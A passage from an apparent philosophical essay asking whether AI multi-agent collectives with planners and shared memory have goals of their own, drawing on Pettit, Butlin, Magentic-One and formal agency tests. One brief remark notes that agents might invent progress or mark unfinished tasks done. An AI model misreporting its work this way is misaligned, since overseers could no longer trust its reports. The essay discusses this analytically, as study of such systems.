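Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil even allow that typed-in goals can be a starting point for agency. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated village in which each character began with a paragraph about its job, personality and relationships. For example, the researchers wrote that one character was a pharmacist who loves to help people. The characters remember what happens to them and make new plans based on it, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling them genuine agents within the simulation.

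They therefore disagree with Pettit about systems that never get beyond the goals they were given, such as the robot on the table, which he counts as an agent and they would not.

An AI collective might satisfy both. Suppose the web service often slows down after a disk fills up, so the planner starts having disks cleared before they are 80 per cent full. This may be only a step towards a fast service. But if the operator moves the service to computers on which full disks cause no delay, and the collective still keeps every disk below 80 per cent, it has acquired a target that nobody gave it. (It looks more like a bad habit than like freedom, but people's goals often start that way too.)

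*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets a higher standard, based on theories that start from living bodies. It denies that language models are autonomous agents, partly because a model doesn't generate its own norms or goals and isn't the product of its own activity. A bacterium, by contrast, falls apart if it stops feeding itself, so maintaining itself is a goal of its own. Self-maintenance may well explain how goals first arose in nature, but it seems too strict a requirement for every goal. A charity can decide to spend all its money on vaccines and then close, and it can pursue that goal even though achieving it means ceasing to exist.

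### A history of learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts only if learning has connected its internal states to what it does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives the example of a bird that pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to pick them out. A state of the bird's visual system comes to cause pecking because it correlates with red pellets. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection, so for Dretske the thermostat doesn't act.

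Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or a designer could make the same one. Butlin admits that the requirement needs more defence, but grants it and argues that Dretske's theory is still too lenient. AlexNet, a program that sorts images into a thousand categories, learned to label pictures of pandas "panda". It meets Dretske's conditions but pursues no goal. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

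Systems trained by reinforcement learning can. They receive a numerical reward after each action, and the action also affects the situation they face next. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ (gamma) is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

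Suppose a program is learning to repair the web service. Restarting the servers earns 2 points and ends the exercise. Pausing the database earns nothing, but it lets the program rebuild an index, which earns 10 points and also ends the exercise. If the program's current estimates are 10 for rebuilding and 0 for pausing, and γ is 0.9, then the prediction error for pausing is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for pausing rises and, with repetition, passes 2. The program then pauses the database because doing so lets it rebuild the index.

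Butlin defines an agent as a system whose responses come from learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how much an action contributes to later success. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that such systems may be capable of what we can reasonably call acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead.

By this standard, the robot on the table has no goal if its builder programmed every response, and nor does a network that engineers train to copy a reinforcement learner's response to each situation. But Butlin thinks that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its engineers switch off its learning. The copy and the learner could then behave identically from then on, although only the learner would have goals. A functionalist can accept this only if the two differ in how they work now.

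A system's history still helps us decide what counts as failure. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. The same reasoning can help determine which circumstances are normal for Pettit's robot. If the builder designed the robot for well-lit rooms, its mistakes in the dark don't count against its having the goal. So a system's origin can help us work out which goal it has, even if the origin isn't what gives it that goal.

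In 2022, Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, so this argument no longer covers many of the models in use. But if an engineer has just assembled a collective from models that had never worked together, the models could have goals by Butlin's standard while the collective has none. The collective might acquire goals by recording which early steps led to lasting repairs and coming to prefer those steps.

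### What corporations show

Founders usually decide what a company, church or club is for before it has done anything, and often write this into a charter. Pettit describes such groups as bodies established for certain purposes. Suppose the founder of a lifeboat society decreed in 1880 that it should rescue sailors. Nobody in the society today chose that purpose, but the society still launches a boat when a ship is in distress. If an assigned purpose couldn't be a group's own goal, we would have to say that only the founder, who died a century ago, ever had the goal of rescuing sailors.

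Outsiders can give a group its goals, as when a parliament creates a railway company by statute or a parent company sets up a subsidiary and gives it targets. So an AI collective can have goals of its own even though its operator, unlike most founders, is outside the group. Members can often amend a charter, while few AI collectives can change their instructions, which makes them less independent than most corporations. They can still have goals, just as a charity does when nobody may amend its charter.

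The comparison is less effective against van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, since they accept assigned goals and the lifeboat society will soon have formed others, such as opening a station further north. It works better against Butlin. When a new fire brigade puts out a fire on its first day, the firefighters have learned their trade, but the brigade has not yet learned anything. Butlin could say that the goal of putting out the first fire belonged only to the firefighters, and that the brigade acquires a goal of its own as it gains experience. This is consistent, but the brigade may behave exactly the same way at the second fire as at the first.

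### Four things called the collective's goal

When people ask whether an AI collective has its own goal, the word "goal" may refer to the operator's instruction, the dispositions the models acquired in training, the subgoals the planner writes, or an end that the joint behaviour serves although no component states it.

The instruction is the easiest place to find an assigned goal, but a written goal isn't always the one that guides behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, describe systems built on language models that pursue goals written in ordinary language and stored in a form people can read. If nothing in a collective reads the instruction "Keep the service within 200 milliseconds", it expresses only the operator's wish. It becomes the collective's goal once a slow response reliably causes the collective to look for the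 cause and fix it. If the operator changes the figure to 300 and the collective starts tolerating response times up to that limit, the collective has changed its goal, just as a subsidiary does when its parent company revises its targets.

Training may have made every model in the collective reluctant to delete data, but this reluctance belongs first to the models. A company doesn't have a policy of honesty just because its employees all happen to be honest, and hiring a thief would show whether it has one. The operator could test the collective in the same way by replacing the third worker with a more careless model. If data start to disappear and nothing in the collective responds, protecting data was never the collective's goal. If the other components detect the deletion, restore the files and stop the worker from doing it again, both the collective and its members have that goal.

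The planner's subgoals, such as finding the cause of a delay or adding an index, serve a further end, but they are still goals. Someone who goes to the kitchen because they want tea also wants to get to the kitchen. A subgoal is at first the planner's, and it becomes the collective's if the other components keep working towards it and correct course without the planner's prompting. Such subgoals are the clearest examples of ends that the collective set for itself.

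A goal that none of a collective's components has stated would be the most distinctively the collective's own, because it wouldn't belong to anyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* suggests that a system can achieve long-run goals even if none of its core components wants to achieve any. The commenter thinks this is common in corporations and sees something similar in systems built on language models. The collective that made its home page fast and let the other pages become slow may be an example.

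Observers can easily attribute unstated goals to a collective that has none. Suppose that, as precautions, the first worker adds 20 milliseconds to every measurement and the planner orders a repair whenever the reported figure exceeds 180. The collective then acts whenever the true response time exceeds 160 milliseconds, a figure that appears nowhere in its instructions or messages. Its hidden goal could be to stay below 160, but its behavior could equally be explained by a goal of staying below 180 and beliefs that are always 20 milliseconds too high.

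The operator can distinguish a false belief from a hidden goal by correcting the measurements. If the collective then waits until the true figure reaches 180, it had only a false belief. The home page case needs the same check, with the first worker now measuring every page. If the collective only lacked information about its service, it will begin to repair the slow pages. If it still keeps only the changes that speed up the home page, we have much better reason to say that its goal is a fast home page.

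### States that both represent and motivate

*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023), an article in the journal *Inquiry*, argues that corporations have no goals of their own, wherever their goals came from, and no beliefs either. The argument is directed at realists about group agents, who hold that a group has mental states that don't reduce to its members' states. It has two premises:

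- Premise 1: If corporations have such mental states, the best realist explanation of what they do uses only basic states that either represent or motivate, never both.
- Premise 2: The best realist explanation of what they do needs a state that both represents and motivates.

It follows that corporations don't have such states.

The first premise depends on whether human desires only motivate or also represent something, which is disputed. Some philosophers think that wanting to smoke, for example, is believing that one has a reason to smoke. But people can want a cigarette while believing that they have no reason at all to smoke. On this theory they disagree with themselves, and one person's desires would conflict with another's beliefs in countless similar cases. According to the article, it is simpler to suppose that desires only motivate. Desires can be felt vividly, as thirst is on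 a hot day, and they often persist whatever the evidence. People can even want to watch a film because they think it is bad.

For the second premise, the article argues that a fire brigade that receives an alarm from a school must have a single state that both registers the fire and motivates the response. If the brigade instead had a standing desire to put out fires and a separate belief that the school is on fire, as a realist would naturally say, the two could fail to connect, and the brigade could believe that the school was burning without being moved to act. The article considers this unacceptable, because putting out fires is central to being a fire brigade. It raises the same objection to saying that the belief causes a new desire, or that the belief and desire together make up an intention.

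This demands too tight a connection. A brigade on strike may know that the school is burning and stay where it is, but it is still a fire brigade. A goal is central to an agent if it reliably moves the agent to act in normal circumstances. The brigade's training and procedures are meant to make that connection reliable.

The double state also has its own problem, because it is unclear what it represents when nothing is burning. If it represents nothing, it is just a desire. If it represents that fires ought to be put out, the brigade still needs a separate belief that the school is on fire, and the two could again fail to connect. And if the state exists only while there is a fire, the brigade has no central aim the rest of the time.

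Someone could also accept the fire brigade example and conclude that some desires do represent. The article replies that we know human desires from experience, whereas we credit a brigade with desires only because of a contested theory. But a functionalist has no reason to expect a brigade's desires to resemble thirst, and the article concedes that any corporate desires would almost certainly be calm.

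We can tell an AI collective's goals from its beliefs in the same way as the warehouse's target and stock record, by seeing which one the collective changes when the two don't match. This works even when both are sentences in the same text file, which might seem to make AI collectives more exposed to the argument. For example, the goal and the belief could be adjacent lines of the shared memory that read "response time: at most 200 milliseconds" and "response time: 350 milliseconds".

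A single entry can be harder to classify. Suppose the second worker writes "disk 4 full", and the third worker clears any disk that appears in such an entry. The entry both reports a fact and prompts a repair, so it looks like the state the article ascribes to the fire brigade. But the operator can separate these two roles by forbidding all changes for an hour. If the planner still uses the entry to explain the delay and decide what to do afterwards, the entry works as a belief without triggering the repair, so the motivation came from the collective's standing tendency to clear full disks.

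Shared text creates a problem that the warehouse is less likely to have. An entry such as "old backups: delete" could be a worker's note of what it has just done or an order for someone else to do it. If the planner reads it as a report and the third worker reads it as an order, the same words contribute to a belief in the planner and a goal in the worker. This is a misunderstanding rather than a double state, and the designer can prevent it by marking each entry as a report or an instruction.

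Some designs do combine belief and goal in a single state, as when a reading above 200 milliseconds directly restarts the servers and nothing else in the system uses the reading. The article's argument would apply best to a collective made up entirely of such triggers, but Pettit would already exclude it for the same reason he excludes the thermostat. A collective that keeps its beliefs separate from its goals can know that the service is slow and still put off the repair until the nightly backup has finished.

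## Inspecting the design: does a shared memory plus a planner satisfy the conditions?

We mostly have to infer from outside how a company's beliefs and goals work, but the engineer of an AI collective can read the program that joins its parts, see the text each model receives, and follow every entry in the shared memory. So it should be possible to check the web service against the three conditions one at a time.

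### How the loop runs

A language model does nothing between calls. It receives a text and produces another, and it retains nothing of the exchange unless something passes the text back to it later. The planner and the workers therefore depend on an ordinary program that decides when to call each model, what to put in its prompt and where to store its answer. Suppose the response time has risen to 350 milliseconds. One round then goes like this:

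1. The program collects the operator's instruction, the latest measurements and the list of changes from the shared memory, and sends them to the planner.
2. The planner writes a plan (find the cause, repair it, measure again), and the program stores it in the memory.
3. The program sends each worker its assignment, along with whatever the worker needs from the memory.
4. The workers search the logs or change the settings, and write their results into the memory.
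5. The program calls the planner again with the new entries. The planner compares them with the 200-millisecond target and continues, changes the plan or declares the job finished.

If the program called the planner again without the new entries, the planner would probably write much the same plan as before.

### From blackboards to ledgers

The idea of programs cooperating through a common store is half a century old. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, names Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed between 1971 and 1976, as the first blackboard system. Erman and Lesser (1975), in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, describe how it divided the work among programs called knowledge sources, each covering one area, such as the sounds of English or its grammar. The knowledge sources wrote guesses on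 a shared blackboard, and each became active when the blackboard showed a pattern it could work on. For example, one might guess that a stretch of sound was the word "sea", and another might reject that guess because the sentence needed a verb.

No knowledge source had information about which others existed, and there was no planner. Erman and Lesser argued against predefined central control because the right moment to use a knowledge source may depend on conditions that several others have created together. The system could still correct itself, because the blackboard recorded which guesses supported which. When a guess failed, the system could go back to that point without starting again.

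*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes a simulated village in which each character has its own memory stream, a dated list of sentences about what the character has seen and done. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program scores each entry for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, and gives the model only the entries with the highest totals. Two or three times a day, the model also draws general conclusions, called reflections, from recent entries, and these are added to the stream. When a user asks Klaus, a student in the village, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chooses a neighbour he often passes if he has only the raw entries. With reflections, he chooses Maria, who shares his enthusiasm for research.

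Plans go into the same stream. Klaus's plan has him eat lunch once and then go to the library. Without it, the model would send him to lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. At each step, the program prompts the model to judge whether anything the character has just seen calls for a reaction. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

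Each memory stream belongs to one character, so this design makes the characters candidates for agency, but not the village. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and five characters turned up, which is a joint action like the human chain on the beach.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system in which a planner, called the Orchestrator, directs four workers that browse the web, read files, write programs and run them. The Orchestrator keeps two written records. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses and the plan. In the progress ledger, the Orchestrator records before every step whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which worker should act next, and what that worker should do.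 A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or fails to make progress. When the counter passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the facts and writes a new plan.

Fourney and colleagues also replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which worker should act next. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, fell by 31 per cent. But this change removed the ledgers, the planning, the progress checks and the instructions to workers all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the ledgers contributed.

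### Two later designs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). It then creates subagents, which search for information in their own contexts and return their findings. The lead agent decides whether more research is needed, and a separate agent adds citations at the end.

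In June 2025, the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they were working. The memory preserved the lead agent's plan, but the subagents didn't share information through it. In an early version, the lead agent gave such vague instructions that one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A memory that all three read and wrote might have revealed the overlap.

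The system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. This isn't good evidence of group agency, because a team can also do better just by processing more text. On a different test, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

The second design is from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes its account of running hundreds of agents on one project at once. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge decides whether the project is complete. Cursor first tried having the agents coordinate through shared files, without planners. According to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of Cursor's post, this caused bottlenecks and made the agents risk-averse, so Cursor gave them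 separate roles.

### Representation

The web service's memory contains the line "response time: 350 milliseconds". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, would probably count this as a belief. They propose that a character in the simulated village believes something if a sentence to that effect is in its memory stream, and they argue that most leading theories of belief support this. On some theories, believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true, and the characters are disposed to act as if their stored sentences were true. On others, a belief is an inner representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour, and the stored sentences fit that description. The exceptions include theories that tie belief to conscious experience and theories that define it by how human minds in particular work.

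But their argument depends on what the sentence does, and the program around the model determines that. A stored sentence functions as a belief only if it changes with the evidence, something reads it, and its content affects what the system does.

A memory that only grows can fail the first of these requirements. Suppose it contains the entry "database has lost customer orders" and, further down, "false alarm, no orders lost". The scoring rule in *Generative Agents* wouldn't guarantee that the correction ranks above the original entry. The model would probably rate the loss as more important than the false alarm. The rule also bases recency on when the program last retrieved an entry, so an old entry that it keeps retrieving still counts as recent.

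Stricter records help with this. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a mathematical research system whose ledger gives every task an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Automated checks keep the entries complete and coherent, which is meant to stop agents from using vague language to invent progress. But a worker could presumably still mark an unfinished task as done, so the status follows the evidence only if something also checks the work.

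Reading can fail too. *AgentX* (2025) explains that in Magentic-One, every worker receives the Orchestrator's facts and plan but passes on only a summary of what its tools returned. Workers must also clear their contexts after each new plan, so if a worker noticed that a disk was filling up but left this out of its summary, the collective would lose the information.

The last requirement is the easiest to overlook, because a system that doesn't use its memory may still act correctly. If the planner orders an index for every slowdown, it will be right whenever a slow query is the cause, even if it doesn't use the second worker's report.

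Some beliefs may not be in the memory. The planner expects an index to speed up a query because it learned this in training, and nobody wrote it down. Magentic-One adds some of this knowledge to the common record as educated guesses, which workers can use and later findings can correct.

### Motivation

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat desires similarly. A character desires something if its memory contains a sentence saying that it does, and this sentence leads to the right behaviour. Isabella's intention to hold a party leads her to invite guests and decorate the café. By Pettit's standard, we would also want to know what she does when something goes wrong, such as finding the café closed on the day. *Generative Agents* reports a smaller case, in which a user changes the status of her stove to "burning" and she turns it off and makes her breakfast again.

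For the web service, something has to compare the latest reading with the target, and the result has to affect what the collective does next. Magentic-One makes this comparison before every step, when the Orchestrator considers whether the task is complete. Cursor uses a separate judge, so the comparison needn't take place in the planner. But if the judge's verdict only went into a monthly report, the target would have little effect on the collective's behavior.

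The collective's goal also depends on when the loop stops. Magentic-One finishes when the Orchestrator decides that the task is complete, or when it runs out of attempts or time. Suppose the program likewise shut down the loop as soon as the web service's response time fell to 180 milliseconds. If the service slowed down again an hour later, nothing would happen until the operator started a new task. The collective would have the goal of *getting* the response time below 200 milliseconds, but not the goal of *keeping* it there, which is what the operator asked for. To have that goal, it must continue measuring the response time and call the planner whenever it rises. A timer that runs the first worker every minute would be enough.

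### Processing

An operator who copies each report by hand between four chat windows is doing the processing, much as if they had typed every instruction. This is true even if every message is the same as in the automatic version.

It would be different if the operator only pressed a "continue" button after each step, without reading anything. The engineer can check this by replacing the operator with a timer. If the repairs go just as well, the system was already doing the processing on its own.

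Many real systems are somewhere in between. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a design with much the same progress ledger as Magentic-One, but the user has to approve each new plan. A collective that needs this approval can still form its own plans, just as a company that needs its owner's consent for large purchases still works out for itself what to buy. But if the user rewrites every plan, the collective is hardly deciding for itself what to do.

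The system must also be able to handle results nobody foresaw. When Fourney and colleagues removed the workers that write and run programs, the remaining workers sometimes found another way to do a task that should have required running code. For example, the file-reading worker read the program and predicted its output. This is the kind of purposive flexibility Pettit looks for, although we can't tell from the example how much of it came from the Orchestrator.

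A planner doesn't have to do all of this. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system whose members have no memories of their own and communicate only through a blackboard. Planning is one of several roles, another member looks for contradictions, and a control unit chooses who acts next. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), a central agent posts requests on the blackboard, and the other agents decide whether to respond. The central agent still has the overall task, but it doesn't assign the parts.

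### Five variants of the web service

Small changes to the design can break one condition and leave the others intact.

| Variant | Representation | Motivation | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory nobody reads.** Workers file reports, but each just repeats its original assignment. | No. The entries follow the evidence but affect nothing. | No. A reading of 350 milliseconds leads to no correction. | No. Nothing combines the reports with the target. |
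| **Memory without a planner.** Workers read the memory and choose their own tasks. | Yes, if they act on one another's entries. | Only if a worker or a rule compares the readings with the target. | Yes, if each entry can prompt the next step, as on a blackboard. |
| **Planner without lasting memory.** The program empties the planner's context after each repair. | Yes, but the beliefs last only as long as the repair. | Yes, if the program supplies the target again each time. | Yes, within one repair, but failed repairs teach it nothing. |
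| **Fixed script.** A slow reading makes the program add a server and then restart the database. | Barely. The reading only starts the script. | Barely. A slow service always gets the same response. | Only read literally. No finding can change the steps. |
| **Full loop.** The planner and workers read, act, measure and revise. | Yes, if the entries change with the evidence and affect decisions. | Yes, if a missed target leads to further attempts. | Yes, if the system moves from step to step without the operator. |

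The second variant is the hardest to judge. Hearsay-II shows that a system can revise its guesses without a planner, but it only had to interpret speech. A web service also needs workers to make risky repairs. If every worker prefers a safe task, the memory may contain an accurate description of the fault for days while nobody fixes it. The collective would then have the belief, but its goal would be too weak to make it act. Cursor's agents may have had a similar problem when they coordinated through files alone.

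The planner without lasting memory could be an agent, but perhaps a new one for each repair. If a disk fills up every night, the planner has to find the cause again each time. Anthropic's system avoids a milder form of this problem by saving the plan outside the lead agent's context. The company can also resume a run from where an error interrupted it, so some component failures don't end the work.

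### The links that matter

The full loop can have all the right parts and still fail. Suppose a programming error makes the program read the shared memory only once, when it starts, and send the planner that copy every time. The workers still file their reports, the planner still writes plans, and a diagram of the components looks the same. But changes in the response time never reach the planner, so the collective is no better off than one whose memory nobody reads.

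Whether the design meets the conditions therefore depends on the causal links between its parts, which a list of parts doesn't show. Measurements have to change the record, and the record has to change what the planner and the workers do. A gap between the record and the target has to lead to a correction, and its result has to change the record in turn. The system must also keep this cycle going by itself and vary the correction to suit the fault. If the web service does all this, it meets the three conditions as a functionalist understands them.

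The engineer can confirm only some of these links by reading the program. The code shows that the second worker's report reaches the planner's prompt, but not whether the report affects the planner's output. Finding that out requires an experiment, such as the earlier test with a report that contradicts the plan.

Finding every link in a system also doesn't show whether the agent is the collective or only the planner, with the workers as its tools. In Magentic-One, nearly all the links run through the Orchestrator, which writes both ledgers and decides whether the task is complete. In a blackboard system whose members have no private memories, the record belongs to no single member, and several members may contribute to each decision.

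## Formal tests for a collective agent

An engineer who has traced every link in the web service may still not know whether the agent is the whole collective or only the planner. Some researchers have tried to develop tests that settle such questions by calculation. The earliest tests are for single systems, and two recent ones are for groups.

### Tests for single systems

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's idea that we can describe the same thing either mechanically or in terms of beliefs and goals. It compares a description of a system as a device, which directly specifies what the system does for each input, with a description of it as an agent, which specifies its goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour.

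MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The score is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, more or less competently, instead of guessing fifty-fifty:

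0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score depends on what we allow as a goal. If a system's goal could be to do exactly what it does, every fully predictable system would get the maximum, so MacDermott and colleagues let us define goals over outcomes other than the system's own actions.

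A system can also produce a good outcome by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (*Discovering Agents*, 2022) give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. They object that the 2018 test might count the rock as an agent, because it depends only on what a system actually does. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

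A thermostat fails this test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. As with the body run from Mars, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

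### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They call a group a collective agent when a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what happens, even when someone intervenes, for example by changing the effects of an action. This test is more demanding than ordinary interpretation, which List accepts as evidence of agency. The users who mistook a timer for something watching over their web service could have discovered the error by causing a fault that a restart doesn't fix.

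The framework defines an agent relative to a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. A decision-maker has a rule for what to do in each situation it may observe. It is an agent relative to a utility function if its rule always maximises expected utility, however we change the rest of the model. (The framework also allows other standards of rationality.)

By this definition, everything is an agent relative to some utility function. If every outcome has a utility of 5, no choice is better than any other, so whatever the rock does is optimal. This description of the rock never makes a false prediction because it rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose rule differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model. This excludes the rock but, taken literally, still allows a machine that changes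 its rule for no reason, since it also maximises a constant utility. So we also need a utility function that makes some outcomes better than others.

The simpler model has to be an *abstraction* of the detailed one. Suppose the detailed model of the web service includes the planner, the workers, the queries and the disks, while the simpler one has a single agent that chooses a repair. We need one rule for translating the detailed model's outcomes into the simpler model's, and another for translating interventions. We can then predict the effect of an intervention, such as filling a disk, either by making the change in the detailed model and translating the outcome, or by translating the intervention and applying it to the simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if both methods give every outcome the same probability, for every intervention that we can translate. A valid abstraction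 is *strong* if every possible intervention on the simpler model corresponds to one on the detailed model.

### The actor and the critic

Some systems trained by reinforcement learning have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Neither part maximises the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, even if that prediction is wrong. The critic's utility depends only on accuracy, so it does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

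Suppose the actor can either restart the servers, which makes the service fast 30 per cent of the time, or add an index, which does so 80 per cent of the time. A fast service earns a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.9, and a slow service earns it with a probability of 0.1. An accurate critic predicts:

- Restart: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34
- Index: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The actor therefore adds an index. If an engineer improves restarts so that they work 90 per cent of the time, the prediction for a restart rises to 0.82 and the actor restarts the servers instead. If the engineer leaves restarts alone but swaps the rewards, so that a slow service usually earns the reward, the predictions become 0.66 for a restart and 0.26 for an index. The actor again chooses a restart, because it usually fails. In each of the three cases, a single agent that wanted the reward would make the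 same choice as the actor.

Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the actor and critic as a single agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that the single agent's utility is the reward. The proof resolves the puzzle of why the pair seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world (here, whether the service is fast) when a standard method for analysing incentives suggests that neither member has one.

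The simpler model has no critic, so it can't represent an intervention on the critic alone. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.34 and 0.74, the actor would keep adding indexes even if the indexes stopped working. The pair therefore counts as one agent only with respect to interventions that leave its internal workings intact. This seems reasonable, because we don't expect someone's desire for tea to predict what they will do after a brain injury. But anyone who claims that an AI collective passes the test should therefore specify which interventions they considered.

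### When the parts don't form an agent

Two agents can have the same goal and still fail the test. Suppose two workers can each use an old database or a new one. The utility for both is 1 if they both use the old one, 2 if they both use the new one, and 0 if they use different ones. If both are using the old database, switching alone would reduce the utility from 1 to 0, so they may both stay with it. A single agent in control of both choices would pick the new database. Jørgensen and colleagues use an example with these numbers to show that the single-agent model can misdescribe two rational agents with a shared goal.

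The model becomes correct if each worker assumes that the other will adapt, because both then choose the new database. A planner that assigns them both to the new database would have the same effect. The example supports List's view that people can share an aim without forming a group agent, and it shows that they may lack a way to change their choices together.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out some collective agents. It concerns a decision-maker in a simpler model that is a strong abstraction of a detailed one. The decision-maker can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

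- The translation preserves everything the decision-maker observes, without merging different observations into one.
- Each of the parts that make up the decision-maker has a rule that stays the same whatever else changes in the model.

Parts that never adapt their rules can't form an agent that adapts, provided the simpler model keeps all the information those parts respond to.

This proviso matters because a test based on coarse records could mistake a scripted workflow for an agent. Suppose one script clears full disks and another adds an index for slow queries. If the simpler model records only that the service was slow, it merges two different observations. When disks begin to fill more often, the system will respond to "slow" by clearing disks more often, as if it had adapted to its circumstances, even though neither script has changed.

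The result is harder to apply to language models whose training has finished. Their weights no longer change, so we could say that the planner and the workers have fixed rules and only observe the shared memory. The second condition would then hold. Alternatively, we could treat each repair as a separate decision and the memory as part of what determines the rule for making it. The rule would then change once the memory recorded that indexes had stopped helping. Kenton and colleagues model a mouse in this second way, putting it in the same situation repeatedly and letting it adapt between trials. This seems the better choice for the web service too, since we want to know whether the collective learns to act differently next time. But Proposition 16 doesn't determine this choice, which is left to whoever models the system.

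### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the single-agent description fits groups that use different voting rules. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world's total. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, makes some citizens want less pollution.

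In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in their countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested its predictions on 500 new interventions. They compared them with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels the countries would choose without an intervention (or the average levels, where the outcome is random).

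They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honest reporting their best strategy. The country then chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Mean absolute error, baseline | Mean absolute error, countries as agents | Error compared with the baseline |
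|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is expected. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each of them, so the country is exactly an agent of the kind in the simpler model. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for median voting is more informative, because the description was not guaranteed to fit. But each country has to settle only one number, so the checkers' contradiction, which requires several connected questions, can't arise here.

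The third result depends on the deciding citizen being drawn at random, so it does not count against every group in which one member decides. The network is given only the changes in the citizens' preferences, not which citizen was drawn, so it cannot predict the draw. This also helps explain why the baseline does so much worse for this rule than for the others. If the same citizen always decided, the country's utility function would be that citizen's, and the simpler model would fit exactly.

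A planner that makes every decision resembles this fixed dictator, so the result doesn't count against planner-led systems. They might even pass too easily, because the test would confirm that a single agent explains what the web service does without showing whether that agent was the collective or just the planner.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. They suggest applying the framework to language models that interact through a shared memory, but leave this for future work.

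### Information that only the group has

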